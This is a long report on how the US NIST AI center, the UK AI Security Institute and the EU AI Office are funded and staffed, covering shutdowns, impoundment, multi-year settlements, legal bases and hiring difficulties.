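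The center may have been able to keep partly operating during the lapse. A shutdown stops new appropriations but doesn't cancel money an agency already holds, and NIST had ended fiscal 2025 with $12.8 million of that year's AI money uncommitted. That money could have paid for staff and contracts in October if the budget office had released it for the new year. It may not have been used this way, because running one small team in an otherwise closed laboratory is awkward. The team depends on computing, security and contracting staff whose own funding may have lapsed.

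Two more shutdowns followed in 2026, but neither affected NIST because President Trump had signed its full-year funding on 23 January, a week before the earlier stopgap ran out. The first shutdown began at the end of January, when six spending bills were still unfinished, and ended on 3 February. The second affected only the Department of Homeland Security and ran from 14 February to 30 April. The center was protected more by luck than by its legal basis, because its funding happened to be in the same bill as that of the Justice Department and NASA.

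### Waiting for permission to spend

The full-year act arrived in January, 114 days into the fiscal year. NIST then needed the budget office to apportion the money, which the office usually does by quarter or by project. An official who spends more than the apportioned amount breaks the Antideficiency Act, even if Congress has appropriated more. The budget office can also attach conditions, such as requiring an agency to get a spending plan approved before it uses part of the money. The autumn 2026 stopgap waived the usual deadlines for apportionment but left the rest of the apportionment law in force.

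Congress also wanted a spending plan signed by the commerce secretary, and the 45-day deadline was 9 March. On 27 March, with almost half the fiscal year gone, NIST was still waiting for the executive branch to approve its part of the plan, so it did not know whether the Commerce Department and the White House would accept how it wanted to divide the laboratory money.

The wait lasted into late March, but it is less certain that it continued into June. A timeline in Gates and Szakal's June presentation still has the label "FY 2026 Spend Plan under Executive Branch review". However, the March version had the same label, and the June timeline also includes steps that had finished months earlier, such as the congressional debate on the 2026 budget. The plan may still have been under review in mid-June, or nobody may have updated the slide.

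NIST still had money despite the missing plan. Its laboratories kept working, and it presumably kept paying salaries and existing contracts. But an agency waiting for approval can most easily put off new commitments, and the center's 2026 allocation was meant for expansion. Until the money arrives, a slow approval affects such a program much as a smaller budget would.

Once a plan exists, NIST has to follow rules to depart from it. Section 505 of the 2026 act required agencies to notify the appropriations committees 30 days before certain kinds of reprogramming. These included creating or eliminating a program, reorganizing or renaming offices, cutting a program's funds or staff by 5%, and increasing a program by more than $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less. The explanatory statement asked agencies to get the committees' approval before reprogramming listed programs, but section 505 required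 only notice.

How far this protects the center depends on what counts as a program. If the center counts as one, NIST would have to notify Congress before taking $550,000 from its $11 million. If the program is NIST's AI work as a whole, which is how NIST usually presents it, the threshold for a cut rises to 5% of $56.0 million:

$$0.05 \times 56.0 = 2.8$$

NIST could then take up to $2.8 million, a quarter of the center's budget, without reaching the threshold for AI funding. It could also move any amount from the center to other AI research, because the program's total would not change. The 30-day rule is therefore better for alerting Congress to large shifts between fields than for protecting a small team within one.

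### Withholding appropriated money

Slow approval can become impoundment, the withholding of money that Congress has appropriated. After President Nixon withheld billions of dollars, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which allows a president to hold money back in two ways. In a deferral, the president postpones spending, but not beyond the end of the fiscal year and only for limited reasons, such as a contingency or a chance to save money through efficiency. Disagreement with the program isn't a permitted reason. In a rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel the money and may withhold it for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress doesn't pass a law agreeing to the cancellation, the president must release the money.

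GAO, which monitors compliance with the act, also allows for "programmatic delays", which the act's text doesn't mention. An agency may lawfully spend slowly because a contract is late or a plan needs work, as long as it is honestly trying to carry out the program. This exception is reasonable, but it makes quiet withholding hard to prove. Outsiders can't tell whether officials took until late March to review a spending plan because they were careful, busy or unwilling.

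NIST's uncommitted AI money from 2025 shows the difficulty. A general freeze would also have held back its quantum and biotechnology money, so the cause was probably specific to AI. Commerce had renamed the center and rewritten its tasks that June, and officials who are redefining a program often postpone its contracts. If that happened here, it would be an ordinary programmatic delay, but a decision about the center's direction would still have slowed its spending without anyone deciding to cut it.

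In late August 2025 the administration tested a weakness in the act by asking Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid near the end of the fiscal year. Much of the money would expire on 30 September, before the 45-day period ended, so the president could withhold it until it expired even if Congress did nothing. Budget specialists call this a pocket rescission. GAO considers it illegal because it lets the president cancel funding without Congress's approval. The administration argued that the act sets no cut-off date for such requests.

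Aid organizations were already suing over withheld funds. On 3 September a federal district judge, Amir Ali, ordered the government to commit the expiring money, including about $4 billion that the president had asked to cancel. An appeals court refused to suspend the order, but on 26 September the Supreme Court suspended it for that $4 billion, with three justices dissenting. The majority thought the government had shown, at that early stage, that the Impoundment Control Act probably bars such private suits under the general law on challenging agency decisions. It also gave weight to the president's conduct of foreign affairs. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that, by its own terms, the act does not affect the claims of parties to lawsuits over impoundment.

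The order was preliminary and did not decide whether pocket rescissions are lawful. But the fiscal year ended four days later, so the order was close to final for that money. If the order's reasoning holds, enforcement falls mainly to GAO, which can sue to force the release of funds. GAO did so only once in the act's first fifty years, in 1975.

The White House can also block money that Congress designates as emergency spending, which becomes available only if the president agrees that there is an emergency. Physics Today reported that the White House canceled construction funding for the National Science Foundation in 2025 on the ground that Congress had "improperly designated" it as emergency spending. The center's funds are part of NIST's regular appropriation and don't carry this condition.

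*Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026), from the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, reviewed two years of such disputes a few weeks before the 2026 stopgap was due to expire. It concluded that protections had worked only where Congress had made them clear and enforceable and put them in statute, and that the administration had frequently ignored instructions in committee reports. The group was arguing for stricter rules, and its broad conclusion doesn't establish that anyone withheld money from NIST. But the conclusion is relevant to NIST's AI center, because the only sum Congress has named for it is in an explanatory statement rather than in statute. The administration has so far had no reason to ignore that instruction, because it wants a larger center than Congress has funded, but little would stop an administration that wanted a smaller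 one.

### Laboratory money does not expire

The center's one real defense against delay is the wording of the appropriations act, which provides the 2026 STRS money "to remain available until expended". Most annual appropriations lapse on 30 September if an agency hasn't committed them, but this money has no such deadline.

It also takes away the main advantage of a pocket rescission, which is that the money expires while it is being withheld. If the budget office withheld STRS funds in August and Congress ignored the request to cancel them, the funds would still be available when the 45 days ran out. The administration would then have to release them or openly break the act.

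Carried-over money can also help under a stopgap. The bar on new activities and the instruction to take the most limited action apply to money that the stopgap itself provides, so NIST could in principle start something new with older funds after giving the 30 days' notice that section 505 requires. But it may have had little left by autumn 2026. It had planned to commit $70.0 million to AI during fiscal 2026, which would have used the year's whole appropriation and $14 million from earlier years. If NIST carried out that plan, it entered the stopgap with almost no reserve for AI. It would have had more left if the late approval had slowed its work.

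Carrying money over doesn't make up for the delay in spending it. A specialist who takes a job at an AI company in November won't come back just because NIST can still pay the salary in April. Congress can also see the unspent balances, because the Commerce Department must report them every quarter, by account and by the year in which Congress provided the money. Appropriators looking for savings start with funds that an agency hasn't used. In the 2026 act, they canceled $60 million of the Economic Development Administration's unspent money, all from earlier appropriations that, like NIST's, had no expiry date.

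## The UK institute's £100 million and its multi-year settlement

Congress has funded the US center one year at a time, and often late. British ministers have promised their institute money for several years ahead, starting with £100 million in April 2023 and most recently adding £120 million in October 2026. When they announced each sum, ministers didn't say what period it covered, so both are hard to compare with an annual budget.

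### What the £100 million was for

The UK government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* first announced the money on 24 April 2023, for the new Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models are large AI models trained on huge amounts of data and usable for many tasks.) Ministers described the money as "initial start-up funding". They planned to spend it on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement" and to run the first trials in public services within six months. Safety was among the taskforce's aims, but the money was not yet meant to fund a testing laboratory.

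By November the plan had changed. Ministers turned the taskforce into the institute, which took over its safety research and its tests of AI models, according to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI capabilities, stayed with policy teams in DSIT. Some of the £100 million may have stayed with those teams, so the institute's own starting budget was probably smaller. DSIT still cited the whole sum in the same paper when it claimed that Britain was funding AI safety more generously than any other country.

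The November paper mentions the taskforce's funding for 2024 to 2025, so ministers had already planned for the financial year ending in March 2025. The £100 million most likely covered that year and the one before it, an average of £50 million a year, though a team recruiting from scratch would normally spend less in its first year.

Neither document records how much the taskforce spent, and other figures from the time don't show it either. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request puts the cost of the Bletchley Park summit at £27.7 million in 2023/24. It does not link that cost to the taskforce's money, so subtracting it from the £100 million would be guesswork.

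### The pledge of November 2023

In the November paper, DSIT also promised the institute "a continuation of the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding as an annual amount" until the end of the decade. This was "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds".

The condition removes much of the promise's apparent value because the institute must show that it still needs the money. DSIT did not explain who would judge this or how. In practice the Treasury would decide, and it already asks every department to justify its spending in a Spending Review. The promise therefore gave the institute little more than a favorable starting point for making its case.

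The pledge also contained no figure. An institute with £60 million a year would have more than DSIT promised if the taskforce had £50 million for 2024/25, but less if it had £70 million. Without the 2024/25 figure, nobody outside government can check whether ministers have kept the pledge.

Ministers also had no budget to pay for it. The 2021 Spending Review, which was then in force, ended in March 2025, and a general election was due by January of that year. Ministers were therefore pledging money that no one had yet allocated and that a different government would probably control.

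Ministers also made the promise in simpler terms. In a press release for the launch, the UK government described the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, as "committing to invest in its safe development for the rest of the decade". The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was becoming "a more permanent structure" (Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). Her letter mentioned no sum of money or legislation, but she attached the paper containing the pledge.

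### The computing projects that Labour dropped

A new government could drop promises of this kind. Labour won the election in July 2024, and in August the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that ministers were dropping two computing projects the Conservatives had announced less than a year earlier. One was an £800 million "exascale" supercomputer at Edinburgh University, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. The other was £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for AI researchers.

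DSIT said the previous government had promised the money without putting it in a budget. In November, the new science secretary, Peter Kyle, told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", as Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reported. A further £300 million for the AI Research Resource went ahead because the funding was already in place, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*.

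So the government kept the money that was already in a budget and dropped the rest. The pledge to the institute also came from the previous government and covered years without a budget, so Labour could have dropped it with the same explanation. Instead, ministers gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26. That was a political choice, made easier because the sum was about a twentieth of the £1.3 billion.

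Kyle's argument was also convenient for a minister accused of making cuts. Times Higher Education reported that Edinburgh University had built a £31 million facility for the project. The government revived the project in the Spending Review of June 2025, seven months after Kyle's remark, when the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

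The episode is good evidence that announced funding is unreliable until it is budgeted, but much weaker evidence that budgeted money is safe, because the government denied having cut any.

### £240 million over four years

The same Spending Review replaced the pledge to the institute with a budget of £240 million. DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures that October in a table of its research and development (R&D) budgets. The budget lasts until March 2030 because British budgeting rules treat R&D as capital spending, and the review set capital budgets for four years but most day-to-day budgets for only three.

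DSIT planned for £60 million in each of the four years, which is £6 million (9%) less than the £66 million for 2025/26, before inflation. The table below shows the plan in millions of pounds, both in cash and in 2025/26 prices. It assumes that prices rise by 2% a year, the Bank of England's target, so the last column is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Financial year | Planned budget | In 2025/26 prices |
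|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 66.0 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 58.8 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 57.7 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 56.5 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 55.4 |

The figure for the last year comes from removing four years of inflation:

$$\frac{60}{1.02^4} \approx 55.4$$

On that assumption, the institute's budget in 2029/30 would buy 16% less than its budget in 2025/26. Raising the £66 million in line with inflation would have cost about £277 million over the four years, £37 million more than the institute got. Higher inflation would widen the gap.

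In a footnote, DSIT described the £240 million as funding "to maintain current operations". The institute could do this with less money if its 2025/26 budget included one-off costs, such as setting up secure computers, but DSIT did not explain the drop. A team that tests each new generation of AI models also can't easily keep its operations the same, because the models keep changing.

Most of the other bodies in DSIT's table did better. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which supports high-risk science, was to rise from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, and funding for the national measurement laboratories' program from £130 million to £145 million. Only the institute's funding and Britain's contribution to EU research programs were to be lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26, and DSIT expected the EU contribution to fall for technical reasons. DSIT's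 whole budget was to grow from £13.9 billion in 2025/26 to £16.5 billion in 2028/29, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*.

The £66 million often quoted as the institute's annual budget is the plan for one year. Multiplying it by four gives £264 million, which is £24 million more than the settlement. People quote the figure partly because the institute does. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still advertised "£66m in funding per financial year", although the plan for that year was £60 million. The page may be out of date, since it also still named DSIT as the parent department, or DSIT may have topped up the budget during the year.

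### Who can change the figures

The 2025 settlement is firmer than the 2023 pledge because the Treasury has included it in agreed budgets, but DSIT kept a good deal of freedom to alter it. The department said to treat its figures "as a guide". It planned to move some money between years, reuse money from programs that underspent, and "deprioritise" investments that weren't producing the expected results.

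The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) noted that this could let DSIT reuse underspends that had previously gone back to the Treasury. If the institute hired slowly one year, DSIT might let it spend the money later, or might give the money to another program. The institute accounts for only about 0.4% of DSIT's planned £58.5 billion for R&D from 2026 to 2030, so ministers could halve or double its budget without much effect on anything else they fund.

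Parliament's annual vote poses little threat to the institute's budget, because the Commons in practice approves what ministers request. Late approval is also less disruptive than in Washington. The Commons doesn't approve the main requests until about July, three months into the financial year, so it votes an advance beforehand, usually 45% of the previous year's total. This "Vote on Account" keeps departments running and rarely causes argument.

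Chancellors are more likely to reopen the figures. Reeves planned to hold a Spending Review every two years, which would put the next one in 2027, with half of the institute's four-year settlement still to run. Chancellors also change budgets between reviews. Kyle told a committee in November 2024 that a single Budget had raised DSIT's R&D funding by 8.5% after inflation, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

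The institute has since benefited from this flexibility. On 24 October 2026, four days before HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), a new chancellor, John Healey, announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute as part of HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This increased the institute's settlement by half, less than seven months into its first year.

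The annual increase depends on how many years the money covers, which Healey did not say in the announcement. He did give an annual figure of £10 million for research on how AI will affect jobs. If the institute spends all of the £120 million by March 2030, its four-year total will be £360 million, an average of £90 million a year. If the money comes in equal parts over three years from April 2027, the annual budget will rise to £100 million. Either increase would more than reverse the fall in the table above. A longer period would mean less each year.

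The settlement must also carry over to a new department. In July 2026, peers asked what would happen to science and technology funding after DSIT's abolition. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Ruth Anderson, answering for the government, said the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Earlier, the government had referred less clearly to "engagement with" the institute. Anderson also confirmed a budget of £9.22 billion for UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, the same figure as in DSIT's table for 2026/27. Computer Weekly reported no similar commitment on the institute's £60 million.

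The institute probably won't lose its funding in the move, and Healey's announcement three months later also suggests it won't. But its new parent department must get the institute's budget from the old one, and departments usually settle such transfers late in the financial year, when the government asks the Commons to approve revised totals. The institute would also leave a department with a large R&D budget, where officials could find it a few million extra pounds fairly easily. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, was more worried about time. He told the Lords that reorganizations of this kind take 12 months, or three generations of frontier AI models.

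### Spending without a law of its own

The institute has spent public money for three years, although Parliament has never passed an act creating it. Parliament's annual vote on spending is not normally enough. The Treasury and the Commons' Public Accounts Committee agreed in 1932 that a department should also have a specific act behind any significant activity that continues from year to year. Otherwise, ministers could use the yearly spending acts, which MPs barely debate, to start permanent programs that Parliament had never properly considered.

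*Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's handbook for officials on public spending, explains the rule and lists several exceptions. A department doesn't need a specific act for routine administration, such as paying staff and renting offices. It can also run a new service without one for up to two years, or for longer if the service costs no more than £1.75 million a year, the limit given in recent editions.

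The two-year exception might have covered the taskforce, which ministers launched in April 2023 as a start-up project, but it can't cover an institute that they describe as permanent. The exception for low-cost services doesn't apply either, because £60 million a year is 34 times its limit. Officials could argue that the institute is routine administration because it is only a team of civil servants, but that would be hard to defend when it also gives grants to researchers around the world.

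A better candidate is the Science and Technology Act 1965. Section 5 allows the Secretary of State to spend money voted by Parliament on carrying out or supporting scientific research and on spreading the results. The act defines research to include technology and the social sciences. Science ministers have used this power for decades to pay for research without asking Parliament for a new law each time.

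Neither the November 2023 paper nor Donelan's letter states which legal power the institute relies on. The most likely source is the 1965 act, because DSIT put the institute in its R&D budget and the institute calls itself a research organization. If the institute does rely on that act, it has a statutory basis, though a general one that doesn't mention AI. Some of its work, such as briefing ministers, would need no special power.

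The move to the center of government could complicate this, because the 1965 act gives the power to a Secretary of State, a title that Cabinet Office ministers usually don't hold. The government could solve the problem with an order transferring the power to another minister, or by having a Secretary of State formally approve the spending. Lawyers would handle either solution, and it would be unlikely to interrupt anyone's work.

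The 1965 act allows ministers to pay for research but doesn't require them to, so a minister could close the institute without breaching the act. An act about the institute itself might not guarantee funding either. ARIA has had its own act since 2022, but that act does not set its budget. When asked in March 2025 about giving the institute regulatory powers, Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, described the government's "ambition" to legislate on the most powerful AI systems (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The institute still had no statutory powers in November 2026, but by then ministers had promised it £360 million.

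### Staff, grants and computers

A four-year budget makes it easier to offer the institute's 100 or more technical specialists long-term jobs. Assuming a specialist costs £150,000 a year, including pension and overheads, the £6 million drop in annual funding between 2025/26 and 2026/27 equals the cost of 40 specialists, though the institute could have saved the money elsewhere. The October 2026 package may add to competition for staff. It included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a center that will use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems, and both will want some of the same experts.

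Grants do not depend heavily on a long settlement. The institute's first grant program, in 2024, was worth £8.5 million, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. On 5 March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on problems such as keeping AI systems under human control. Grants were capped at £200,000, so the fund could support at least 25 projects. The institute promised to announce the winners within 12 weeks, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

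That timetable put the decisions at the end of May, two weeks before the Spending Review. DSIT had not yet published its allocations for 2025/26 when the fund opened. Officials must have known roughly how much money to expect, but they made commitments to researchers without waiting for a four-year budget. The longer settlement lets the institute plan the next round of grants. By November 2026 it was advertising more than £15 million in grants, though in one place it described this as money it could "mobilize", which may include contributions from partners.

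The institute's computing power depends mostly on budgets it doesn't control. It advertises "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of computing equipment through the AI Research Resource and the national supercomputer program. That figure is the value of machines it shares with other researchers, not money it can spend. The arrangement means the institute doesn't have to buy large machines out of its £60 million a year, and it should gain from the twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource that Civil Service World reported in June 2025. But ministers can also reduce the institute's computing power without cutting its budget. When Labour dropped the extra £500 million for the AI Research Resource in 2024, the institute lost priority access to part of a planned expansion.

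## The EU AI Office and its staff posts

The EU AI Office has no funding settlement of its own, unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, whose settlement a chancellor could increase by £120 million just by announcing it. The Office is a directorate within DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, and has to compete with the rest of the department for staff. It needs little money by the Commission's standards, but permission to employ another permanent official is hard to get.

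### An office built from existing posts

Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) provides for the office to be supported from three existing sources. Its officials would be people who already worked on AI in DG CONNECT or whom the department could move from other work. The Commission would pay the office's other staff by shifting money within the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, which funds projects in AI, supercomputing and cybersecurity. That program's AI budget would cover operating costs.

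In a footnote, the Commission added that the AI Office is not a "European Office" as the EU's financial rules define the term. European Offices, such as the Publications Office, each have their own annex in the EU budget and list of posts. The AI Office has neither, so national governments and the European Parliament don't vote on its size.

Denmark, Finland and Sweden were uneasy about this from the start. They asked how the Commission would redistribute the money and wanted reassurance that the office would have enough staff, according to minutes reported in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024). The Commission replied that it was not counting on any additional financing in the MFF for 2021 to 2027. It planned for about 100 staff, with 80 recruited from outside the Commission and 20 transferred from within it.

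Money was lacking partly because the EU adopted that MFF in December 2020, four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act and almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Officials and contract agents

The AI Office can gain an official in three ways. The governments and the Parliament can add a post to the establishment plan, the Commission can transfer a post from another department, or DG CONNECT can move one internally. New posts are rare because the Commission has budgeted for roughly stable staffing during the current multiannual financial framework (MFF). The other two ways take a post away from other work.

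Contract agents don't need such a post, but their contracts are fixed-term, and the Commission can normally employ them in its departments for no more than six years. A specialist who joined in 2024 would have to leave by 2030 or find another kind of EU job, such as by passing a competition to become an official. The office also uses seconded national experts, whom their governments lend to the Commission for a few years.

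Officials' salaries count toward the MFF's limit on administrative spending, while the AI Office's contract agents' pay counts toward the limit that covers Digital Europe. The Commission can still enlarge the office under these limits, but when a category is full, more spending on the AI Office means less on something else, unless the EU draws on special reserves or revises the MFF.

The cost of adding staff is modest. The financial statement attached to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the AI Act, budgets €4.858 million for 48 contract agents and national experts in 2027, or about €101,000 each. It budgets €0.94 million for five officials, or €188,000 each. At the lower rate, 38 more people would cost about €3.8 million a year. Digital Europe has a budget of roughly €8 billion over seven years, so they would take up about 0.3% of its average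 annual spending.

In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical assistance on AI safety, including tests for biological and cyber risks. The same money would have paid 38 contract agents for more than two years. The Commission may have wanted skills that the office can't hire at its own pay rates, rather than a way to avoid adding staff. But it could evidently find millions of euros for the work more easily than it could find permanent posts.

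### Counting the staff

Published headcounts for the office are easy to misread, because some are targets and others include staff who don't work on enforcement. *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (Law Society Gazette, May 2024) reported that the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work on 16 June. *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* (PubAffairs Bruxelles) quoted Thierry Breton, then the internal market commissioner, referring to "its 140 talented women and men". But in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, wrote that the office had only about 85 staff in December 2024, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the Act.

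A year after its launch, the office had grown to more than 100 experts, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had more than 125 staff by autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have made about 160. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the office, gave the total as more than 140, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office had reached the size announced in May 2024 about two years late, and had probably missed its 2025 target. The "more than 125" on the Commission's website is most likely an old figure.

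The total also overstates how many people enforce the AI Act. In CSIS's *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, Sioli said that three or four of the six units develop policy and fund research. About half of the office's staff worked in the compliance and safety units when enforcement began. Those units had 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

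Even the size of the safety unit is uncertain. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure than Virkkunen's. The two counts may date from different times, or only one may include support staff.

| Date | Staff | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 | Planned total: 80 recruits and 20 transfers |
| May 2024 | More than 140 | Announced total, well above the number then in post |
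| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole office, with about 30 on the AI Act |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | Whole office |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole office, with 35 more planned |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | Whole office, with over 40 in the safety unit |
| July 2026 | 71 | Compliance and safety units only |
| During 2027 | About 40 more | Contract positions expected in those two units |

### How 53 posts became 38

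In November 2025 the Commission proposed an omnibus package that would give the office new work. The office would supervise AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. From 2028 it would also run an EU-level "sandbox" where companies can test new systems under supervision. MLex reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the office planned to hire 53 more people.

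In fact 53 was the number of full-time staff that the new work required. The Commission expected to cover 15 of them by reassigning people already in the office: five officials, eight contract agents and two people with IT or administrative skills. Only the rest would be new:

$$53 - 15 = 38$$

All 38 would be contract agents or other external staff, so the European Commission planned no new posts for officials. The 15 reassigned people would have to give up other work. The Commission acknowledged in the statement that the office's staff were already "fully allocated" to implementing the AI Act.

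The statement also gives a third number, 48, which is the 38 new external staff plus 10 existing ones whom the office would reassign. But a footnote on costs describes all 48 as "additional". If the office needed new money only for the 38, the Commission budgeted about €1 million a year more than it needed.

Just before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was expanding the office by "an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies". These were almost certainly the same 38 posts mentioned earlier, because the omnibus had entered into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

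But few if any of these people had started work by that week. Politis reported that the Commission expected about 40 contract positions to become available during 2027, and Nair, a writer for the news site Forkast, gave 8 September 2026 as the deadline for applications. The Commission had budgeted for the new staff to work for half of 2026, so it was at least several months behind its plan.

The Commission requested the 38 recruits for the tasks in the omnibus, not to fill gaps in the office's existing work. It described current staff levels as sufficient for "the current scope of supervision". The recruits will join the compliance and safety units, so some may help to oversee the most advanced models, but the office's duties have grown along with its staff.

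### The €46.5 million figure

People who compare AI safety bodies often give the office's budget as €46.5 million. The figure appears in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The brief describes it as an initial set-up budget "reallocated from existing budgets", but doesn't cite an official document for the figure or say what period and spending it was meant to cover. The Commission's founding decision contains no total. Transformer later repeated the figure and compared it with the £100 million for the British taskforce.

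It is unlikely to be an annual budget. At the Commission's 2025 rates, the 100 people planned in early 2024 would have cost about €11.9 million a year, assuming that the 80 recruits were contract agents and the 20 transfers were officials:

$$80 \times 0.101 + 20 \times 0.188 \approx 11.9$$

On that basis, €46.5 million would have paid for them for almost four years, roughly the time left in the MFF. The match may be a coincidence, since the sum could also include computers, studies and tests, but it makes a multi-year budget more plausible than an annual one. The brief is also imprecise about the British money, which it calls "secured until 2030", although the promise to continue funding until then was separate and conditional. Without a primary source, €46.5 million is best treated as a rough figure for the office's launch.

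### Why the office hires slowly

Permission to hire doesn't guarantee that the AI Office will find anyone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts base pay for the office's senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000 a year, against $126,000 to $175,000 at the British institute. The office pays policy and legal officers in the same range as engineers, which is competitive with British pay for policy and legal work. EU pay depends on grade and seniority, with little adjustment for what a profession earns elsewhere, so the office is at the greatest disadvantage when hiring the specialists it needs to test models.

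EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the pay gap somewhat. That won't sway many people at leading AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, according to Transformer.

Recruitment also takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The office can hire only EU citizens and is under informal pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that few Europeans have the right skills, and that many who have them prefer to work in the United States or in cities such as London and Paris. At least two of the office's staff left for the British institute in 2025.

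Senior posts stayed empty for a long time. Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* reports that three MEPs complained in 2024 about how the European Commission was handling the office's recruitment and leadership. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the job was still vacant the following autumn. About 20 months after the deadline, the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

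The limit on posts may not be the main constraint. It explains why the office depends on temporary staff, but pay and slow procedures explain much of the delay in hiring them. A larger budget would solve neither problem unless the Commission also changed its pay rules or recruited faster. Even so, the office hired 27 technology specialists from two recruitment rounds in 2024, and its safety unit attracted people from Google and the British institute.

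### The dispute over how many are enough

Voss argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone should have more than 200 staff by the end of 2025. He pointed out that Virkkunen had promised a team of that size to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, though fees from the largest platforms help pay for that work. When AI Act enforcement began, the two units had 71 people, about a third of what Voss wanted. Another 40 would bring them to 111.

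In an open letter, eight think tanks similarly asked the Commission to expand its 36-person team to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Neither target comes with a published calculation of how many people each task needs. Voss mainly compared the office with other regulators, which reasonably supports the claim that it is small but gives little reason to choose 200 staff over 150.

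The Commission has responded by emphasizing the quality of its staff and the help they get from others. When Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked in 2026 whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce rules on advanced models, Virkkunen answered that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She added that the EU's cybersecurity agency also supported the Commission, and that from August companies would have to comply with requests for information and model access.

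Müller had asked about capacity, but Virkkunen's last point concerns legal power. A company's duty to give the office access to a model is of limited use if the office has nobody free to test it. Voss was not persuaded either, and in autumn 2026 he complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to a Politico report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

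### What the office can do with its new powers

The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now order companies to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office used its power to require information on 24 August, when it sent its first formal requests to model providers.

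That is evidence against the view that a small office can't enforce the law at all. But requests for information take fewer resources than the office's other powers. A few lawyers can send the same questions to many companies, though staff must then read answers that may each run to hundreds of pages. An evaluation needs specialists and computing power for weeks, and *Regulating AI Agents* found that the office's plan for obtaining computing power was unclear. To impose a fine, the office needs a case that can survive a court challenge from a company with far more lawyers.

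The office is therefore likely to investigate a few cases thoroughly and rely on documents for the rest. The AI Act lets the Commission supplement the office's staff by appointing independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and the office can consult a scientific panel of 60 specialists. These outside experts are advisers, though, and the office's own staff still have to choose the cases, check the results and prepare the decisions.

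Article 64 of the Act requires the Commission to develop the EU's expertise in AI through the office, but doesn't specify how much (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 64*). The Commission could meet that duty with 40 safety staff or with 160, though the larger staff could oversee companies more closely.

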